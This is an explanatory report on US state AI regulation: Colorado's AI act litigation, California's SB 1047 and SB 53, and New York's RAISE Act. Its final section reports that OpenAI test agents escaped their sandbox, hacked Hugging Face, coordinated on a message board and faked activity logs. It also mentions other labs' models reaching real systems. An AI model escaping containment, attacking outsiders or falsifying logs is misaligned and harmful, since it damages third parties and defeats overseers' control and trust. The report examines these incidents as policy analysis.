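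The objection to the law's mandatory disclosures was stronger. A company would have had to describe the risks of discrimination in its own product, and people disagree about what counts as discrimination. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, partly because those definitions were controversial.

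The second argument was that Colorado was regulating business in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively. xAI complained that the law applied wherever software affected a Colorado resident. The company has no offices in Colorado, but it acknowledged that it has customers there. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farms in other states, which makes it harder to defeat a state law by pointing to its effects outside the state.

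xAI's other arguments were that key terms such as "high-risk" were too vague to follow, and that the diversity exception violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by favouring some groups over others.

The new law undercuts much of this case. It contains neither the diversity exception nor the old definition of algorithmic discrimination, and most of the disclosures it requires are factual, such as which software a company used. xAI could still attack the phrase "materially influence" as vague, or argue that the law reaches too far beyond Colorado.

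xAI may also have to show that the new law affects it. The law excludes a general chatbot if its developer does not market it for the decisions the law covers and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. In its complaint, however, xAI described how recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and how mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. xAI could avoid most of the new duties by forbidding such uses, but it would give up some business.

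### What the court suspended

To stop a law before trial, a plaintiff normally asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks enforcement while the case continues. The plaintiff has to show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. xAI has not had to show either, because Weiser agreed to delay enforcement.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) is two pages long and does not assess xAI's arguments. It bars the attorney general from starting any investigation or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for an injunction. The order covers SB 24-205 and any replacement "enacted during this legislative session". The legislature passed SB 26-189 before the session closed and Polis signed it just after, but lawyers have treated the order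 as covering it.

The order protects every company, not only xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* explains that violations during the protected period will be safe from penalties and investigation. Even if Colorado eventually wins, Weiser's successor can't punish those violations later.

The order gives xAI 28 days to act but does not make clear whether they run from the passage of replacement legislation or from the adoption of the rules that implement it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the legislation, which gives a deadline of June 11, 2026, and HR Dive read the order similarly. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement to wait until Weiser had finished his rules. Counting from the rules fits the circumstances better, since the rules will determine what xAI has to do, and enforcement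 was still on hold in October.

On that reading, the protected period will run into 2027. If the final rules appear on December 20, 2026, xAI would have until January 17 to file its request. If the judge took 60 days from then to decide, the ruling would come on March 18 and the protection would end on April 1. In that case, companies could ignore the law for its first three months without risking a state penalty. The order does not specify what happens if xAI never files, though Weiser's office could ask the court to lift the suspension.

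The magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, gave several reasons for granting the request, including that the suspension would not harm anybody outside the case. This is doubtful if the new law helps people, because borrowers and job applicants lose the benefit of enforcement while the suspension lasts. Nobody in the case spoke for them. In April, though, the judge had little reason to consider this at length, since the old law had not taken effect and its replacement was only a possibility.

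### Writing the rules

Weiser's office published its first draft rules on August 11, 2026. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reported that they offered two ways to decide when software is more than a trivial factor in a decision, a "low threshold" and a "high threshold". A revised draft on October 6 adopted "Standard 2". The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed that choice, so Standard 2 was probably the higher threshold.

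The Chamber still objected to how the draft would establish influence. Under the draft, the state presumes that software materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the outcome was consistent with it. The company can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw, who wrote the Chamber's comments, argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation.

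The objection has some merit. Suppose a recruiter sees a software recommendation but ignores it. If the software recommends rejecting 80% of applicants, it will agree with about 80 of every 100 rejections by coincidence, and the presumption will apply to all 80. But only the employer can show how the recruiter reached those decisions, and without a presumption, an investigator would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. It seems reasonable to avoid that problem by requiring the employer to keep a short record of the reasons, provided that the state accepts ordinary records as rebuttal.

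The Chamber also opposed these requirements:

- naming each source of personal data, including individual data brokers, when a general category might do;
- giving people the score or ranking that the software produced, which could help someone work out how a fraud or credit model operates;
- listing within 15 days every outside company that holds relevant data;
- following detailed procedures for human review that go beyond the statute.

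The argument against disclosing scores is more convincing for fraud detection than for hiring. A fraudster could use a score to test which lies work, but a rejected applicant needs her score to tell whether the software hurt her chances.

By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay in calling the draft rules a positive step that still left companies ways to evade their duties. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams told the hearing on October 26 that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

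At the same hearing, technology and banking groups pushed Weiser to address the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber had asked for at least 12 months after the final rules, a grace period or, if neither was possible, a staged start. Weiser's office kept the January 1 date but wrote in a cover letter that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance.

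The Chamber wanted a binding rule because a policy in a letter is easy to change, and it noted that the letter does not define "egregious". The next attorney general could enforce the law more strictly as soon as the court allows enforcement. If the policy continues, a company that breaks the law by mistake faces little risk, since such cases are not a priority and the company would usually get 60 days to fix the problem. A company that breaks the law knowingly could face a case without first getting that time, but only over violations that occur after the court's protection ends.

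The legislature included one way to check what the attorney general does. Each January, starting in 2028, his office must tell legislators how many cases it has filed, how many cure periods it has offered and how many companies failed to meet them. But this duty is in the same subsection as the cure period, and that subsection expires on January 1, 2030. Unless the legislature changes that, Colorado will get only two reports, in 2028 and 2029.

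Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC* that the start date was still in place on November 20. The statute gives the attorney general until January 1 to adopt the rules on explanations and consumer rights. The duties will apply from that day unless a judge blocks them or the legislature acts again, but an order bars the attorney general, the only official who can enforce them, from doing so. Private discrimination suits can continue because the order binds only the attorney general.

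The repeated changes will also make the next law harder to enforce, because companies have learned that waiting to comply can save them money. Those that waited avoided the expense of preparing a full risk programme for February 2026 to meet duties that no longer exist.

### An order to sue and a law that preempts

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 is the main federal attempt to stop such laws. It criticised Colorado's by name and said that the ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. Proskauer describe the order as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting state laws. It gave several federal bodies a task:

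- The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list state laws that it considered onerous, and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law that changes truthful AI output conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

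The Justice Department still needs a judge to strike down a state law. Losing broadband money might persuade a state to change its law, but the state can keep the law and go without the money. A policy statement explains how an agency reads a statute, but judges don't have to accept that reading.

An agency can write a regulation that preempts state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject. Congress could also preempt state AI laws itself, but it has not yet done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December 2025 supporters failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In the executive order, issued soon afterwards, the president asked White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

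The administration has continued to press the states. Its entry into the Colorado case was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in July 2026, two months after the state repealed it.

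A Minnesota case shows that federal support for a lawsuit may matter little if the state defends its law. In 2026 the state banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic intimate images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI sued on free-speech grounds five days before the ban took effect on August 1, and that the Justice Department filed in support of the company.

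The judge refused to block the law. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he found that "the balance of equities weighs heavily in favor of the state", meaning that an injunction would have harmed the public more than its absence would harm xAI. He also held against xAI that it had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

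In Colorado, xAI waited almost 23 months after Polis signed the law to sue. Because Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, no judge considered whether that was too long. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Colorado's law had a distant start date and kept changing. The laws also covered different subjects, and a state can more easily show an urgent need to stop fake intimate images than to require yearly impact assessments.

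### Challenges to pricing laws

Two laws on pricing software faced similar lawsuits. In March 2025, Berkeley, California, banned software that recommends rents to landlords. Critics say such software helps landlords coordinate and charge more than they would if they competed. RealPage, a large seller of the software, sued in April, before the ban took effect. It argued that its recommendations are speech and that the city was prohibiting lawful advice. Berkeley put the ban on hold while the case was pending.

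New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act lets businesses use a customer's personal data to set an individual price, but they must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued in July 2025, six days before the law was due to take effect. It argued that the state was forcing shops to display a misleading warning that would scare customers away from discounts.

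The state's attorney general, Letitia James, defended the law but agreed not to enforce it until after a ruling. In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit. He relied on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets governments require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate public interest and isn't too burdensome. The required sentence was true of any price the law covered, even if shops disliked its tone. The law took effect in November 2025, four months late.

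| Law | When the suit came | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | 82 days before the start date | Agreed to suspend enforcement, then repealed the law | Never applied |
| Berkeley's rent software ban | Weeks before the start date | Put the ban on hold | Did not start on time |
| New York's pricing disclosure | Six days before the start date | Agreed to a short delay and defended the law | In force since November 2025 |
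| Minnesota's nudification ban | Five days before the start date | Defended the law | In force since August 2026; xAI has appealed |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and governments may be more willing to defend laws they expect courts to uphold. Still, the New York ruling is good news for Colorado's new law. A notice that software helped decide a loan is factual, much like a notice about a price. The longer explanations Colorado requires are easier to challenge, because a company could argue that they are burdensome or require it to interpret how a complex model works.

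*Zauderer* does not help a city defend a ban. If a judge accepted that rent recommendations are protected speech, Berkeley would have to justify prohibiting them, which is usually harder than justifying a required label. The city could respond that it was regulating how landlords set prices, and that this is conduct rather than speech.

### What it costs to defend a law

A company can gain a great deal from a lawsuit even if it never wins. RealPage wanted to protect its business in Berkeley, but its suit also warns other cities considering a ban. It can therefore make sense for the company to spend more on the case than its Berkeley customers are worth.

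The city faces an unequal risk. Under federal civil rights law, a plaintiff who wins a constitutional case against a state official or a local government can usually recover its legal fees. A government that wins can normally recover its own fees only if the suit was frivolous. Let D be the government's own legal costs, P the plaintiff's fees, and q the probability that the government loses. The expected cost of defending the law is

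D + q × P.

Suppose D is $400,000, P is $1 million and q is 30%, all invented figures. The expected cost is then $700,000, which is nearly $6 for each of Berkeley's roughly 124,000 residents but less than four cents for each resident of New York State. A state attorney general also has staff lawyers who defend statutes, while a small city may have to hire specialists.

Even a state can be short of money for a particular law. Colorado's legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 to implement SB 26-189. At a hypothetical $500 an hour, that would buy about 92 hours from an outside law firm, and xAI's complaint alone is 75 pages long. The department can draw on its general budget to defend the law, but its lawyers then have less time for other cases. Chung listed avoiding litigation costs among his reasons for suspending enforcement.

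The rules on attorney's fees also give governments a reason to repeal a challenged law early. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who has won only a preliminary injunction can't collect fees if the government then repeals the law and the case ends. A city that expects to lose can therefore repeal its law before the final judgment and avoid paying the plaintiff's lawyers. If it litigates to final judgment and loses, it has to pay both sides' lawyers and still loses the law.

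## What governors' vetoes and amendments removed

Colorado's legislature repealed the state's first AI law before it took effect. In other states, governors stopped or weakened AI bills. Between September 2024 and October 2025, Gavin Newsom of California vetoed two major AI bills and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed one. In December 2025, Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, but only after legislators agreed to replace its text.

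### What SB 1047 would have done

The California Legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

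The developer's duties began before the model existed:

- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check.
- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, it had to test for critical harms and keep records that would let others repeat the tests.
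- Every year from 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor, who could see unredacted documents, and a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance.
- Within 72 hours, it had to report any incident that raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model, even if nobody had been hurt.

The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported dangers to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, even if the company had broken no law.

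Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could demand a developer's unredacted safety protocol and audit report, and ask a judge to order the developer to comply, for example by halting a release. But a developer owed a fine only if its violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

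### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for imposing strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

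His first point is a reason to cover more models, but the veto left the large ones without these rules as well. His second point suits hiring or lending software better than frontier models. A model that drafts emails for one customer may help another design a weapon, so the setting in which most people use it is weak evidence of the worst it can do.

Newsom wrote that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable", and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not criticise the attorney general's powers.

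Supporters of the bill made the same argument about waiting. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," Wiener said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed him. After the veto, a co-sponsor said in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's most promising opportunity for responsible guardrails. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), replied that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as its global hub.

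The two sides disagreed about how much evidence of danger a state needs before it restricts a technology. Rules based on thin evidence may be useless, but a state that waits for stronger evidence may act too late. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published its final report in June 2025.

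### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer sets its own standards, publishes them and must follow them | Weakened |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | No limit | Dropped |
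| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even without harm | Within 15 days, mostly after death or injury; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Fines | 10% of computing cost, then 30%; harm or imminent danger required | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm required | Lower, but easier to impose |
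| Court orders and damages | Available to the attorney general | None in the act | Dropped |
| Updates to the definitions | A state agency could change the computing thresholds | A state department can only recommend changes | Weakened |
| Cloud computing companies | Had to check customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model | No duty | Dropped |
| Report on each new model | None | Required | Added |
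| Plan for a public computing cluster | Included | Included | Kept |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in which model thefts must be reported, as well as in their reporting deadlines. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that could help make biological weapons but had not yet used it, SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. SB 53 counts the theft of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

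SB 53's fines are higher than SB 1047's for some violations and lower for others. A developer whose only violation was failing to publish its safety plan would probably have faced just a court order under SB 1047, but can owe up to $1 million under SB 53. If a violation killed people, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been at least $10 million for any model above the bill's cost threshold, or at least ten times SB 53's maximum.

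SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. But its fines apply only to large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), so a small developer that hides an incident faces no fine under the act. SB 1047's fines would have applied to every developer it covered.

Whistleblowers who sue under SB 53 can win a court order and legal fees but not damages, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). An engineer fired for reporting a danger would need another law to recover lost pay.

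### Who made the cuts

Legislators removed several of these powers before SB 53 reached Newsom. In July 2025 the bill still required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. It would also have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. A developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons, according to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

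Amendments on September 5 removed all three. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and took away contractors' whistleblower protection. *SB 53* (2025), the second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". Legislators also knew that Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so it is hard to separate his influence from the industry's.

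CalChamber and two technology trade groups objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations. Legislators kept the fine and did not add the requested period.

Much of SB 53 comes from the experts' report. The report recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks, and compared them with tobacco companies that had concealed what they knew about smoking. It also recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law. SB 53 includes all of these measures to some degree.

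The report does not explain the cuts. According to the committee, the audit requirement had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. The experts warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The business groups quoted that warning, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the example, but SB 53 kept its revenue threshold. It also kept SB 1047's computing threshold, so it did little to address Newsom's complaint that small models might be dangerous.

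Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported SB 53 as a way to implement the experts' principle of "trust but verify", and said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed. Without outside audits, though, the state has to do most of the verifying. Legislative analysts estimated in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) that the Office of Emergency Services might need low millions of dollars a year to handle reports. They estimated that the attorney general's department might need a few hundred thousand dollars or more if it hired enforcement staff, which at the low end would pay for only a few lawyers.

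### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill in June 2025. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, wanted a stronger law than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul's December draft replaced their entire text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

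New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. City & State reported that Governor Hochul and legislators initially refused to compromise, but then agreed to use California's law as the base and add a few stronger provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 and the amendments the following March.

The table compares the version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that passed in June with its agreed replacement, the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

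| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | No limit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
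| Which incidents count | Those that show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly those that cause death or injury |
| State access to the safety plan | Almost unredacted, on request | No right to an unredacted copy |
| Court orders | Available to the attorney general | None in the act |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight office | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
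| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

Two violations could have cost a developer $40 million under the June version and can cost $4 million under the final one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is a drop from 8% of revenue to 0.8%.

The new definition of a large developer exempts some companies that the legislature meant to cover. A start-up that spends $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have had every duty under the June version, but it has only the lighter duties of a small frontier developer under the final one. As in California, only large developers can be fined for breaking those duties.

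Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That objection could justify clearer definitions, but it doesn't explain a 90% cut in fines. Lobbyists for AI companies had pressed her to remove the limit on releases, Finger Lakes Public Radio (2025) reported. Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC argued that copying California would create "a de facto national standard", according to WSHU (2025). Bores called California's law a good first step.

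Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticized the limit on releases for giving the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. This overstates the power, because the attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a judge. But the judge would have had little guidance, since there is no agreed test for when a model is too dangerous to release.

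Without the limit, a developer can publish an honest assessment that its model poses a catastrophic risk, release the model anyway, and still comply with the act, provided its own safety framework allows the release.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists three changes (narrower scope, lower fines and a later start) and fairly describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. But the list omits the removal of two provisions, the limit on releases and the power to seek court orders, which were the state's main means of preventing harm.

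New York did gain a better-equipped regulator. The June version sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division but provided no dedicated staff. Under the final version, large developers pay for an office that can write binding rules, including new reporting requirements. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the legislature also kept the 72-hour reporting deadline despite strong efforts to extend it to as many as 15 days. The office could use its rules to recover some of the lost information, but only the legislature can restore the higher fines.

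### Two vetoes of laws on automated decisions

Virginia's HB 2094 contained much the same duties as Colorado's first law, including reasonable care and impact assessments, but its enforcement provisions were mild. Only the attorney general could sue, companies had 45 days to fix a violation, and the maximum fine was $1,000, or $10,000 for a wilful violation.

Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. He argued in his veto message that a rigid framework would discourage investment and jobs in a fast-moving industry, and would most burden start-ups without large legal departments. He added that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and the use of data already protected consumers.

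California's SB 7 would have required employers to give written notice of software they use to manage workers, and prohibited them from relying solely on it to discipline or dismiss anyone. A human reviewer would have had to check decisions that relied mainly on the software. The state's Labor Commissioner could have enforced these rules, with a fine of $500 per violation.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. He shared the concern about harm to workers, but objected that the bill required any business using even innocuous tools to give notice, and that it restricted use of the tools too broadly. He also wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked. Those rules overlap with the bill on notice and access to data, so his objection that the bill might duplicate them has some basis, but they do not include SB 7's ban on dismissing a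 worker by software alone.

### Enforcement, scope or cost

The governors' stated objections were far more about scope and cost than enforcement. Newsom thought SB 1047 covered the wrong models and SB 7 covered too many tools. Youngkin worried about the cost to small firms, and Hochul about broad and unclear duties.

The frontier bills lost much of their enforcement. In both states, the final law has lower maximum fines than the earlier bill, no limit on dangerous releases and no express power to seek court orders. California also dropped outside audits. Coverage also narrowed, because most duties now depend on revenue. However, both states kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised.

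The other two bills, HB 2094 and SB 7, were vetoed even though their fines were small and Virginia's bill gave companies time to correct mistakes. This suggests that strong enforcement is not governors' main target. Both bills would have covered large numbers of ordinary businesses, while the frontier laws apply to a handful of developers. A bill with wide coverage may therefore be vetoed even if its penalties are light.

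Any simple rule about which bills governors reject has exceptions in other states. Colorado's governor signed a broad law in 2024 despite his reservations, and in 2026 Illinois's governor signed a frontier AI law that requires yearly outside audits. Three vetoes and one negotiated rewrite are too few to separate the effects of scope, cost and enforcement, especially since Newsom issued two of the vetoes.

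The comparison also leaves out bills that died in committee and provisions that sponsors gave up before a final vote. The California committee's September analysis describes New York's bill as protecting whistleblowers, with fines of $10,000 per violation, but it cites an earlier draft. The bill no longer had that protection when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, before Hochul began to negotiate.

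## Frontier AI laws in their first year

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked another company, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. By December there was no public sign that anyone had paid a penalty under the law.

### What SB 53 requires, step by step

A developer first works out for itself whether the law applies. Under the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the threshold of 10^26 operations counts later training as well as the original run. A developer that takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it therefore has a frontier model. The $500 million revenue test includes affiliated companies and is based on the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first exceeds that amount in 2026 takes on the full duties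 in 2027.

A large developer must then write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the framework describes the developer's risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, internal governance and protection of model weights (the values a model has learned). The developer must also explain how it uses national and international standards. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

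Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release each new frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. They can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security.

Other information goes to officials.

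| Item | When it is due | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | The public | Read it, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | By the release of a new model | The public | Read it, apart from redactions |
| Summary of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | Look for patterns of risk |
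| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Respond to the emergency |
| Employee's report of a danger | No deadline | Attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | Investigate; the attorney general can also sue |

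A critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

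A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

Developers may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates. An engineer on a product team who discovers a danger may instead have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

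### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, cuts the ordinary deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and creates an office that can write further rules. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly outside audits, but the audits and the law's framework duties don't start until January 2028.

All three laws rely on frameworks that developers write themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this approach as an emerging consensus and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

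New York's shorter deadline could help officials warn other potential victims. But it applies only to incidents developers must report, and the state's definition of those incidents, like California's, mostly requires death or injury. Unless the new office asks developers to report more, New York might not hear about an incident like the OpenAI attack any sooner.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

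The models had reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test. They broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16, 2026. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

An outside investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they could communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported.

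Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He was clearly right about the first three categories, because nobody stole OpenAI's weights, there were no reported injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

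The fourth category is less clear. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. KQED reads it as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking. Agents that falsify their logs could be deceiving their developer in a way the test was not meant to produce. The state would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is harder. METR's findings about the logs appeared in late August, after Snow testified, so he may not have known about them.

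Other developers had similar incidents. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the same hearing that her company had checked about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems. A contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. She said one of the models was not a frontier model. If it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53's incident rules would not have applied to it even if someone had been hurt.

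Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its systems. Snow acknowledged that officials had learned of all these incidents from voluntary public disclosures, not from legally required reports. If Snow's reading is correct, companies that kept quiet would not have broken any reporting duty.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed the earlier bill would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because SB 1047's reporting duty did not depend on anyone being hurt. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company, Mission Local reported. The dispute is over whether the state should be told when a developer's own models attack another company, and few people had asked for the law to cover every breach.

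### What the state has received

Developers and members of the public can submit reports through the state's Cal OES web portal. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether any had arrived. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number.

He had little obligation to be more specific. The public cannot get incident reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can receive them, but possibly with what companies call trade secrets redacted, CalMatters (2025) reported. The summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models are also confidential. A large developer on the default schedule would have sent about three or four of these summaries by December 2026, and the public would not know if it had sent none.

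This resembles null compliance under New York City's hiring law, where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. There are several possible reasons why nobody has seen a California incident report:

- There was no incident that met the definition.
- A developer had one and did not report it.
- A developer reported it, and the state kept it confidential.

The first official figures are due in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised, combined information about incidents every year, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack.

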